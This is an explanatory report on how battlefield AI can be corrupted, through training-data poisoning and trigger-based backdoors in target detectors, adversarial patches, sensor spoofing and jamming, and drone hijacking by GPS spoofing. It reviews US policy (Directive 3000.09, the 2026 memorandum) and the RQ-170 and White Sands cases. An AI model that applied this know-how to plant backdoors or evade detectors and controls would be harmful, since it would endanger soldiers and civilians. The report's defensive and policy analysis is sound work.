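# Corrupted Military AI: Hijacking, Poisoning and Fail-Safe Control of Battlefield Decision Algorithms

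## What battlefield decision algorithms are and how an enemy can corrupt them

A battlefield decision algorithm is software that identifies targets, recommends military actions or carries them out. A decision-support system gives commanders assessments or recommendations but does not itself act. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Last-mile targeting, a term used in *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), falls between the two. It refers to software that guides a weapon through the end of its flight, for instance after the weapon has lost contact with its operator.

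Armed forces already depend on such software. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military uses a system called Maven for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran. Russia, China and Israel are adopting their own decision-support systems. This dependence gives an enemy something new to attack, and some American writers want to exploit it against rivals. *From Data to Victory*, an article from the US National Defense University's press, counts degrading an adversary's data and models as part of "analytic superiority". *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a Lieber Institute post, argues that the United States should secretly corrupt the data rival militaries use to build their systems.

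### From training data to action

A hypothetical drone circles over a front line with a camera, a small munition and a target detector, a model that marks and names the vehicles in each image. The drone sends its detections by radio to a command post, where decision-support software combines them with other reports and recommends targets. An officer approves or rejects each recommendation, and the drone attacks the approved targets. An enemy might want this system to overlook a tank or strike a bus.

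**Training data.** Long before the flight, engineers collect images of vehicles and annotators label them. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels. Data poisoning means altering those images or labels so that the finished model errs in a way the attacker wants. The attacker needs to control only part of the training set and never has to go near the drone. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) notes that most organisations rely on public or commercial datasets because collecting and labelling data is expensive. That leaves them open to tampering by suppliers as well as insiders.

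Crude poisoning makes a detector worse at everything, so a competent test will reveal it. A backdoor is harder to find because it is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose the poisoned images teach the detector to ignore any vehicle with a certain marking. It performs normally on unmarked vehicles, so the engineers' tests find nothing, and the enemy paints the marking on its tanks in wartime. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. On a battlefield, the later input is the easier of the two to control because the enemy decides how its own tanks look. The 2025 TNO experiment measured how well poisoning works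 on a military vehicle detector.

**The model.** Developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained. Anyone who can change that file can plant a backdoor or hide ordinary malicious code in it. Smith and Ingram note that in early 2024 investigators found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a public repository, and that such models were still appearing a year later. Engineers must also compress a model to fit a drone's small computer. Researchers have shown that this compression can trigger a planted behaviour, so a model that passes testing at full size may still misbehave once compressed. These attacks require access to a supplier, a repository or the developer's own network.

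**Sensor input.** An evasion attack makes a trained model err by changing its input. An attacker can alter the digital image between the camera and the detector, but this requires access to the drone's computer. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper from TNO, calls this improbable in military systems because of their strict cybersecurity. An attacker can also alter the scene itself, for example with an adversarial patch, a printed or painted pattern meant to make an image-recognition model err. Anyone can attach one to a vehicle they own.

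The Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Allies used inflatable tanks in 1944 to persuade German reconnaissance that the invasion would come at Calais. The decoys had to look like tanks because people were studying the photographs. A pattern that fools an AI model, however, may look to a person like a few stray marks.

To find such a pattern, an attacker needs information about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries. An enemy will seldom be able to submit even a hundred queries to a drone in flight. It could instead train a substitute model and find patterns that fool it. These patterns can also fool the original model,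 but not reliably.

Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver false signals that it accepts as real, while jamming drowns a signal in noise so that nothing can receive it. The survey *Advancing Security in Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes how spoofing a road vehicle's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can create phantom objects, and how jamming its GPS can obscure its location. On the imagined drone, a spoofed navigation signal could attach the wrong coordinates to a real tank. The attacker needs a transmitter within range but no access to the software.

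Military AI is harder to fool when it uses several sensors. Paint that hides a tank from a colour camera, for example, does little to hide the heat of its engine from a thermal camera. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, runs a programme called SABER that attacks military AI to test it. One of the programme's test vehicles has colour cameras and lidar, and another has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA told bidders in *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) that the attacking team must consider effects on multiple sensors.

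*A Review on C3I Systems' Security* (Ahmad, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2021) describes how command software typically recommends a plan. The software estimates the situation from incoming reports, compares that estimate with the mission's goal to generate possible plans, and selects one to present to the commander. A false detection passes through all three steps as though it were true, so the command post can produce the wrong order even when every program works as designed.

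An intruder on the network can also slow the software down or flood it with false detections. According to the Belfer Center, the purpose of such a flood might be to cause so many false alarms that operators stop trusting the system and switch it off.

An officer's approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Watson (2026) argues in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that algorithms increasingly determine which information is visible and which targets come first, so they shape the decision before anyone makes it. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, warns of misidentified targets "even where a human remains formally in control". People also tend to defer to a machine's advice, which psychologists call automation bias.

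Some errors are easier for the officer to catch than others. A careful officer may well notice that the detector has labelled a bus as a missile launcher if the picture is sharp. But if the detector has missed a tank, the officer sees no recommendation to question. The enemy needs no additional access at this step, because the effects of the earlier corruption carry through to the officer's screen.

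Hijacking means gaining control over what a system does. To hijack a drone, an attacker has to send an order that it accepts as genuine, shift its estimate of its own position, or run code on its computer. Jamming the command link doesn't give the attacker control, but it triggers the drone's lost-link behaviour, the routine its makers programmed for a loss of contact. An enemy who knows the routine can plan for what the drone will do.

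It is uncertain which of these routes an enemy would choose. Smith and Ingram hold that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find it more practical to interfere with the software around a model than to attack the model mathematically. Civilian evidence fits this view. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found 100 deliberate evasions among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The fraudsters had simply cropped, masked or blurred images.

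Military evidence is thin. DARPA observed in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that demonstrations came mostly from laboratories, where researchers control the data and can inspect the model. In its description of *SABER*, the agency concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Laboratory success rates may therefore not hold in the field, but the lack of evidence does not mean that the risks are low.

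### Errors without an enemy

Detectors also fail without being attacked. A drone trained on summer images may miss vehicles under snow. Specialists call such input out-of-distribution, meaning it comes from a different time, and possibly different conditions, than the training data. DARPA distinguishes this natural loss of performance, which researchers have studied extensively, from deliberate manipulation.

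Errors caused by snow need a different remedy from errors caused by an enemy. Training on a few thousand winter photographs may solve the snow problem, because snow does not react to what the engineers do, but an enemy whose pattern stops working will look for another one. An enemy also places the error where it does the most damage, while snow hides vehicles regardless of whose they are or what they are about to do. The command post usually cannot tell from a single missed tank whether snow or an enemy caused the error.

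### Average error and worst-case error

Before fielding a detector, developers test it on images that they kept out of the training set. If those images resemble what the drone will encounter, the error rate predicts fairly well how the detector will perform in ordinary use. It is of little use for predicting performance under attack, because an attacker searches for the input that the detector handles worst, not a typical one. According to the Belfer Center, the data behind a model is finite, but an attacker can create infinite variations.

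A formula makes the difference exact. Let x₁ to xₙ be the vehicles in a test. Let *a* stand for a way of presenting a vehicle to the camera: the angle, the light, the mud, the netting, the paint. Let e(xᵢ, a) equal 1 if the detector errs on vehicle xᵢ under presentation *a*, and 0 if it is right. Then:

average error = (1/n) Σᵢ meanₐ e(xᵢ, a)  ≤  (1/n) Σᵢ maxₐ e(xᵢ, a) = worst-case error

The left side averages over all presentations of each vehicle, while the right side takes the presentation of each vehicle that is worst for the detector.

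Suppose a vehicle can be presented in 50 ways, and the detector has a 2% chance of failing on each. A test that photographs each vehicle in one randomly chosen presentation will find an average error of about 2%. But the enemy needs only one presentation that defeats the detector. If failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the 50 will do so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, so the detector's worst-case error is about 64%.

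Assuming independence is a simplification, because a truck that is hard to recognise in one light tends to be hard to recognise in another. This correlation lowers the figure, but a real attacker can choose among far more than 50 patterns, which raises it.

Worst-case error is also an upper limit, which an enemy can reach only by knowing where the failures lie. An enemy who picks a paint scheme without that knowledge still faces a detector that is right 98% of the time. Because access to information about the system matters so much, evaluators vary it. White-box attacks rest on generous assumptions about the attacker, and Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers use them mainly to test systems against worst-case adversaries. DARPA planned to give its attacking team different amounts of information about the systems under test, to see how much each level of access helps an attacker.

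Developers can reduce worst-case error. The best-known method, adversarial training, generates attacks during training and adds them to the data with their correct labels. It takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so an army that uses it to resist attacks may see more everyday mistakes. The record of published defences is also discouraging. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that defeated 13 of them by tailoring its attacks to each one. They add that widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that exist for some cryptography.

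### Fail-safe, fail-deadly and positive control

If some attacks will succeed, designers have to decide what a weapon does after something has gone wrong. A fail-safe system responds to a fault or a loss of control by entering its least harmful state. What counts as going wrong depends partly on how it is defined, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons gives an official definition.

The US Air Force used the phrase "fail-safe" for its nuclear bombers. In 1958 its chief of staff described the concept to the Joint Chiefs of Staff (*Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*). Bombers would take off on warning of an attack, and their crews would turn back at a set point unless they had received the "go" word.

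Positive control means that only a deliberate, authenticated human act can trigger the use of force. Strategic Air Command gave this name to the system it used for its bombers. According to the National Security Archive, aircraft on alert were to stay in their orbits unless go-code orders directed them towards Soviet territory.

The bombers combined positive control with fail-safe design, but a weapon can have one without the other. A drone that attacks only on an officer's authenticated command is under positive control. If the same drone flies on after losing its link until it runs out of fuel over a town, it is not fail-safe.

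A fail-deadly system, the reverse of a fail-safe one, is designed to act when control is lost. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, in service from 1985, could send launch orders to nuclear missiles if its sensors detected a nuclear strike, even with the high command destroyed. It was meant to deter an attack by ensuring that an enemy would gain nothing from killing the commanders first.

This choice changes what each kind of attack achieves. Jamming a fail-safe bomber's radio sends it home, so an enemy who wanted to provoke a strike would have to forge the go word. With a fail-deadly weapon, cutting communications brings the strike closer. Neither design nor authentication prevents an officer from giving a genuine order based on a false detection. Such an order still leads to an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against persons or objects that commanders or operators did not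 mean to attack.

Which action is "least harmful" also depends on the mission. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target. It can usually fail safely by breaking off, then returning or coming down on empty ground. The commander loses a munition and an opportunity, but if the target was a gun shelling friendly troops, those troops also remain under fire.

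Holding fire can be the deadliest choice for a missile-defence battery. Suppose a battery loses contact with headquarters while its radar shows a fast object approaching a town, and it may have only minutes to act. Holding fire will kill people in the town if the object is a missile, while firing will kill the passengers if it is an airliner. The less harmful setting for lost contact depends on how likely the object is to be a missile and how much harm each mistake would do. Firing may be the better choice during a bombardment with the airspace closed, but in peacetime the same battery with the same fault should almost certainly hold fire. An enemy can try to cause either mistake, by spoofing missiles to draw fire or by jamming the link of a battery that holds fire whenever it loses contact.

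## The Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive and its 2026 rewrite

The US Department of Defense regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first version in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, approved a longer one in January 2023. That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the department's fullest public statement of how such weapons can fail and what their makers must do about it. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another rewrite.

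The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself onto a tank is semi-autonomous if a person selected that tank or the formation it belongs to. A weapon sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a model of tank does not count as a "specific target group". Last-mile targeting is therefore usually semi-autonomous, provided the weapon keeps to the target its operator chose before the link failed.

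The directive does not cover mines, unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. The last exclusion is large because it seems to include decision-support systems at command posts, which never fire anything. Software that cues and ranks targets does count as part of a semi-autonomous weapon when engineers build it into one. The directive would cover the hypothetical drone over the front line, but probably not the software that recommends targets to its officer.

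### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines a weapon's failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an inability to perform as its designers intended. The glossary lists a dozen causes. Half are accidents or mistakes: human error, faulty interaction between people and machines, malfunctions, degraded communications, coding errors and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The rest are enemy actions: cyberattack, infiltration of the industrial supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures.

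The list covers data poisoning and adversarial patches, though it names neither. An enemy who slips poisoned images into a supplier's dataset has infiltrated the supply chain, and a pattern printed on a truck is a countermeasure, like an inflatable tank. The list comes almost word for word from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which is older than the first published adversarial patches.

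Because the definition of failure includes the word "perceived", a working weapon counts as having failed if its crew wrongly believes that it has stopped working properly. An attacker who floods operators with false alarms until they switch a system off is trying to cause this kind of failure.

The directive's definition of an unintended engagement covers force against the wrong target and collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A strike on the right tank can therefore qualify if it also destroys the clinic next door. The 2012 definition applied only if the force caused damage. The 2023 version drops that condition, so a missile that narrowly misses an airliner now counts.

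The definition depends on what people intended, so corrupted advice makes it harder to apply. Suppose a corrupted system identifies a bus as a missile launcher, and an officer approves the strike. The officer meant to hit that object but not to hit a bus. The natural reading is that the engagement was unintended, though a lawyer could argue that it was intended.

A detector that overlooks a tank has also failed, but it has not caused an unintended engagement. To minimise failure, according to a sentence the department added in 2023, designers must make unintended engagements acceptably rare and limited while the weapon still meets its "mission objectives". The department thereby rejected the idea that a weapon is safest when it holds fire, which would make little sense for a missile-defence battery. It set no figure for an acceptable level of unintended engagements. If an enemy blinds a weapon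 without redirecting it, the 2023 sentence covers that failure only through its reference to mission objectives.

### What designers and testers must do

The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person does not have to approve each strike. An officer could comply by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets, so the directive requires much less than positive control. Its protection against corruption comes mostly from more specific rules.

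**Testing against an enemy who adapts.** Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". To follow this rule, a test team has to play an opponent who changes tactics after each failure, so the tests measure something closer to worst-case error than to average error. How close depends on which countermeasures the team considers practicable. If it assumes that no enemy will obtain the model, it will leave out white-box attacks, and its results will be a poor guide to a war in which the enemy has recovered a crashed drone. The Pentagon also may not have enough testers and ranges for this work.

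Testing continues after the weapon enters service. The armed service that owns it must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests, and must retest the software after modifications to confirm that critical safety features still work. Testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new input data. That would let an army correct a detector soon after the enemy adopts a new paint scheme. But the new images would come from a battlefield where the enemy can manipulate what the cameras record, so hurried retraining also gives the enemy another chance to poison the data.

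A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a commander gives a loitering munition forty minutes and a stretch of farmland ten kilometres wide. Even if an enemy has poisoned its detector, the munition should not attack a bus in the next town, or attack anything after the forty minutes are up.

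This rule comes nearest to a fail-safe of any in the directive, and its great advantage is that it works even if no one notices that the detector is corrupt. But the munition needs an accurate position, so a false navigation signal could shift the permitted area onto the town. If jamming prevents the munition from consulting the operator, it can only break off. The directive does not specify what the munition should do after breaking off, such as flying home or coming down in a field. The limit also does not help people inside the area.

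**Anti-tamper design and cybersecurity.** Anti-tamper design makes it hard for someone who captures a weapon to open, copy or alter it. If the weapon has a learned detector, this also protects the model, which an enemy could otherwise extract and search for weaknesses. The directive leaves the technical detail to other Pentagon standards and bases the strength of protection on the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could do. A small jamming drone may need less protection than a cruise missile.

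Cybersecurity keeps intruders out of computers, but it doesn't stop an enemy from fooling a weapon's AI with a pattern painted on a truck. The directive therefore also requires weapons that use AI to be resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". Researchers have broken so many published defences against such attacks that a programme manager would find it hard to prove compliance. The requirement is better understood as an aim that testers can use to compare designs.

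Since 2023, the directive has required a weapon's technologies and data sources to be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This rule bears most directly on data poisoning. If auditors can trace each batch of training images to its supplier, they can look for gaps in custody and remove suspect batches. Auditing is less useful against a handful of altered images with plausible labels from a trusted supplier. It is even harder to explain why a large neural network labelled a particular truck as a tank.

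The directive requires a weapon's interface to show trained operators what the weapon is doing, which actions they must perform and how to switch its functions on and off. It also incorporates the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, including "governable", which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This ability helps only when the link to the weapon still works and the operator can see the unintended behaviour. An operator would not see, for example, that the system had failed to detect a tank.

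NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains a very similar principle of governability and commits the allies to protecting their AI from interference, manipulation and sabotage. Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy on "dependable" AI, implements ethical principles that require military AI to be reliable, robust and secure. Both documents apply to military AI in general, so they cover the decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out, although the Pentagon's own AI principles cover it too. Sam Bresnick's 2024 study *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a review of dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, describes similar concerns among Chinese defence experts about their own forces' data and the security of the networks that carry it.

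### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Directive 3000.09 requires two approvals for autonomous weapons in addition to the testing, legal review and acquisition process that most Pentagon weapons go through. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon before formal development begins. Before it enters service, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the Vice Chairman must approve it again.

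At the development stage they review the design and plans, checking, for example, that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to anything that is not a target, and that the test plans cover possible enemy action. At the fielding stage they verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is monitoring changes in its "operational environment, data inputs, and use". A working group of policy, legal, testing and military staff supports them.

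Several kinds of weapon skip this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

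The defensive weapons on this list may select only equipment as targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. They are exempt because they may have only seconds to act, which also leaves their operators little time to notice a spoofed radar track. Early research is also exempt from the review. Michael Horowitz, who headed the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. He also said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

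The deputy secretary of defense may waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text allowed three named officials to request a waiver and did not let the waiver cover the legal review. The 2023 clause names four officials, joined by "or", which suggests that any one of them can now request a waiver. It no longer mentions the legal review, but a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, so the omission may have little practical effect.

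The waiver is worrying because urgent need is most likely to arise in wartime, when enemies are also most likely to be attacking the software. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks. Critics have also claimed that, as of 2019, the Pentagon had not required any weapon to undergo senior review. If so, perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed one, or perhaps the exemptions were wide enough to cover programmes with real autonomy. Outsiders have little evidence either way, because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

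The Pentagon's defence is that the senior review is in addition to its other safeguards. A department article reprinted by Army Recognition says that all weapons go through extensive testing, review and management oversight, and that Directive 3000.09 "requires something more". The wording of the waiver supports this defence, because it lifts the requirement for senior approval but leaves the design and testing rules in force. A service that obtains a waiver must still test its weapon against an adaptive enemy. But the waiver removes the check by officials outside the programme. If the service's engineers have underestimated what an enemy can do, those officials will not be able to object before the weapon reaches the field.

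### From the 2012 text to the 2023 text

Horowitz described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change". Lawfare also saw little change in substance but wrote that the new text made clearer which systems needed more scrutiny. The Arms Control Association wrote that the revision appeared intended to ease the path of autonomous weapons by clarifying the review. Both readings can be right, since a programme manager who knows what reviewers will ask can prepare and move faster.

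For the problem of enemy corruption, some of the changes in wording are important.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other constraints |
| Enemy access | Loss of control to unauthorised parties | Interference by unauthorised parties |
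| Data and AI | No specific rule | Auditable data; AI that withstands adversarial attacks |
| Lost communications | Certain weapons must not choose new targets | No specific rule |
| Substantial modifications | New tests | New tests and, for autonomous weapons subject to review, new senior approval |

The change from "loss of control" to "interference" makes the directive fit learned software better, because an enemy can interfere with a drone's operation without hijacking it, for example by painting a pattern on a tank. A modified weapon needs another senior review if its algorithms, or the countermeasures its designers expect it to face, differ substantially from those in the earlier approval.

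The missing rule on lost communications suggests the opposite. In 2012 the department required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle, if it lost its link, engage only targets that an authorised operator had already chosen. This was a fail-safe against jamming, so that an enemy who cut a drone off from its operator would not turn it into a weapon that chose its own targets.

The 2012 rules stated what a weapon must not do when its communications link failed. The 2023 text has no such sentence, though it does not simply permit the behaviour. A weapon with a mode in which it is meant to choose its own targets now counts as autonomous, and its makers must seek senior approval unless another exemption applies. They could have sought approval for such a weapon under the 2012 rules too. The loss is mainly in clarity, because engineers now have to work out the restriction from the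 definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which depends on what designers intend and does not mention jamming.

### The 2026 order and the Gallego letter

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defence secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up deployment. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and adapt commercial and open-source AI. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* discusses the order alongside the Pentagon's recent push to use AI-powered systems in large operations, including those in Venezuela and Iran.

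The same memorandum requires that all AI in national security be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A drone that cannot receive orders seems to fail that test unless it can correct itself. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in a variety of circumstances, including those outside the intended operating conditions. This is weaker than the directive's test against adaptive adversaries, because a detector can cope with snow, dust and darkness and still fail against an enemy who looks for its weaknesses.

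Another clause requires agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The mention of companies probably reflects a dispute earlier in the year. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI developer Anthropic in February and March, after the company rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

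The clause has some security merit. If a vendor can switch off a military system remotely, an enemy who breaks into the vendor's network may be able to do so too. But the vendor may be the first to discover that a model is corrupt, and under the clause it would have to persuade the government to act.

The memorandum gave the department 90 days from 5 June, until 3 September, to revise its rules for autonomous weapons. Standard methods for testing national security AI, which would help to enforce those rules, were due for review a month later, within 120 days, or by 3 October. A joint strategy setting out baseline security practices was due for review by the same date. The annual review gives the department a chance to align the rules with the test methods later.

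A week after the signing, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, warning that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He added that if an American weapon killed soldiers or civilians of a country hosting US forces, that country's government might restrict or revoke US access to its bases or airspace. An enemy would therefore have a reason, he argued, to cause such an incident by manipulating "hastily fielded systems".

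Gallego put six questions to Hegseth and requested answers by 26 June. He asked whether the Pentagon had assessed if adversaries were seeking to use autonomous weapons incidents in this way. He also asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, both by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and as a result of recommendations from decision-support systems.

The letter cites no case in which an enemy has done this, and the attack would be harder than most. The enemy would have to make the weapon strike a particular kind of wrong target, in a country where the incident would cause a political crisis, rather than just make it miss. But the enemy would need to succeed only once and might never be held responsible, since investigators could struggle to tell a manipulated detector from a faulty one. The host government might not care about the difference. Speed adds to the danger mainly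 if it cuts into testing against a live opponent, where engineers would be most likely to find such a weakness before an enemy does.

The 3 September deadline has passed, and as of early December 2026 no revised directive appears to be public. The department may have completed one and kept it internal. The latest public version is from 2023, so people outside the government cannot tell whether the limits on time and area, the adversarial tests or the waiver have changed. Meanwhile, a Senate panel has approved its own rules.

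The Pentagon has set 1 October 2027 as the date for a new four-star command to begin operating, according to a memo of 30 November reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command is to bring together the armed services' scattered drone programmes. Its approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The Pentagon may therefore have to review many more autonomous weapons in the next few years than it did in the directive's first decade.

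How many will need one depends partly on the definitions, and outside experts disagree about how much to change them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and would treat software as a weapon system in its own right if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Under that definition, an enemy who corrupted this software at a command post would be attacking a weapon, even if every drone and missile it directed were working perfectly, and the Pentagon would have to test and protect the software accordingly.

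## Taking over drones: false navigation signals and seized control links

Directive 3000.09 lists jamming and spoofing among the causes of weapon failure. Iran said it had used jamming and then spoofing to capture an American RQ-170 Sentinel in late 2011. The CIA was using the unarmed stealth drone to spy on Iran. US officials denied Iran's claim, and the public evidence does not settle the dispute. The method Iran described was plausible enough that American researchers tested part of it six months later.

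### Iran's capture of the RQ-170

American controllers lost contact with the drone on 29 November 2011. On 4 December Iran announced that it had the aircraft, and Iranian media at first reported that the military had shot it down. State television then showed an almost intact drone with a dented wing and banners covering its underside.

The most detailed version of the hijacking claim comes from the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, which quotes an unnamed engineer working on the captured aircraft. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, and it switched to autopilot and headed for its base in Afghanistan. Without having to break into the control link, they then fed it false GPS positions until it landed in north-eastern Iran, at the spot its computer identified as home. He added that the landing site and the real base were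 at almost the same altitude, and that the difference of a few metres had damaged the drone's belly.

Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said there was no sign of "hostile activity of any kind", according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). A senior official told Fox News that the hijacking claim was "ludicrous". According to a later Fox report on the CIA's review, relayed in Iran Times' *US probe says American pilot may have landed drone in Iran*, one of the drone's three data streams had apparently begun sending bad information, and its operator may have landed it in Iran by mistake. A congressional official familiar with the review ruled out Iranian jamming. But investigators could not reproduce the fault, and *The Rise of the Killer Drones* (Hastings, 2012) reported that the cause was still unclear after a ten-week investigation.

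American experts raised technical objections in the Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?*. Iran would have had to find a stealth aircraft at perhaps 40,000 feet, jam its encrypted signals and then make it accept false ones. The last step looks hardest, because the drone should have been using military GPS, whose encryption makes forgery extremely difficult. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) mentions a conjecture that the drone fell back on open civilian GPS whenever jamming blocked the military signals, in which case Iran needed to forge only the civilian ones. The RQ-170's design is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it had such a fallback.

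The drone's failure to return to base is weaker evidence for a malfunction than it looks. Its makers had programmed it to fly back if it lost its data link, and Dawn (2011), a Pakistani newspaper, reported that this was a key reason US officials doubted Iran's claim. The failure to return is good evidence against jamming alone, but not against the engineer's story, in which the drone followed its return routine and false coordinates took it to the wrong place. The gentle landing fits that story, but it also fits an operator's mistake.

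Iran made a similar but poorly supported claim in 2019, when a Revolutionary Guard commander said that it had brought seven or eight American drones over Syria and Iraq under its control. Bellingcat's *Has Iran Been Hacking U.S. Drones?* (2019) found that the accompanying footage was probably genuine, but found no sign in it that Iran had done more than watch the drones' video. Intercepting video is much easier than steering a drone, and insurgents in Iraq had already intercepted unencrypted American drone video by 2008.

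Most of the experts who spoke to the Christian Science Monitor thought a mechanical or other failure was more likely than a hijacking. Failure is still the better guess based on the public evidence, but it could well be wrong.

### The White Sands experiment

The dispute raised the question of how hard it is to hijack a drone that relies on civilian GPS, which a university could test. A GPS receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, and the civilian ones carried no proof of origin. A nearby transmitter could therefore imitate them with altered timing, and the receiver would compute a false position. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told a U.S. House of Representatives subcommittee in July 2012 that civilian GPS signals were like Monopoly money because they were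 detailed but had no built-in protection against forgery.

Humphreys's team had tried the attack a month earlier at White Sands Missile Range, with the permission of the Department of Homeland Security. The target was the university's own Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter drone that weighed about ten pounds and was of a type police forces used. Its operator ordered it to hover 50 or 60 feet above the desert while the team transmitted counterfeit signals from a hilltop 620 metres away. The signals first matched the real ones and then overpowered them. The team then made the drone's computer register a false climb. The autopilot responded by diving, and a safety pilot had to take over about ten feet above the ground.

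Neither the receiver's standard integrity check nor the altimeter protected the drone. The check discards any satellite signal that disagrees with the others, but the counterfeit signals all agreed with one another. The drone's software estimated height by blending altimeter readings with GPS data. It ignored the height that GPS reported but used the vertical speed, so the false climb still affected the estimate. The software should have treated a conflict between the altimeter and GPS as a warning.

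The team achieved only short-term control. To hold a drone on a chosen course, an attacker must constantly know its true position to within metres, predict how its autopilot will react and estimate where it is trying to go. Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone with such equipment is not difficult, but that fine control "certainly is". Unmanned Systems Technology's *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (2012) described the target as an "unprotected UAV in ideal conditions". That is fair, but the maker sold the drone without protection. The experiment did not involve encrypted military signals, so it lends little support to Iran's account unless the RQ-170 fell back on civilian GPS.

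Humphreys recommended to Congress that non-recreational civil drones above 18 pounds be required to have navigation that resists spoofing. The rule would not have covered the drone he had targeted himself, which was too light.

Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys worked out the theory in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (2014). They count a drone as captured once the attacker can eventually dictate its estimates of its own position and velocity. An overt attacker doesn't try to avoid setting off alarms, but a covert one has to keep the false motion small enough that neither the receiver nor the drone's other sensors detect it, which limits how fast the attacker can pull the drone off course. They studied control after capture mainly in simulation, and their field test achieved only rudimentary control.

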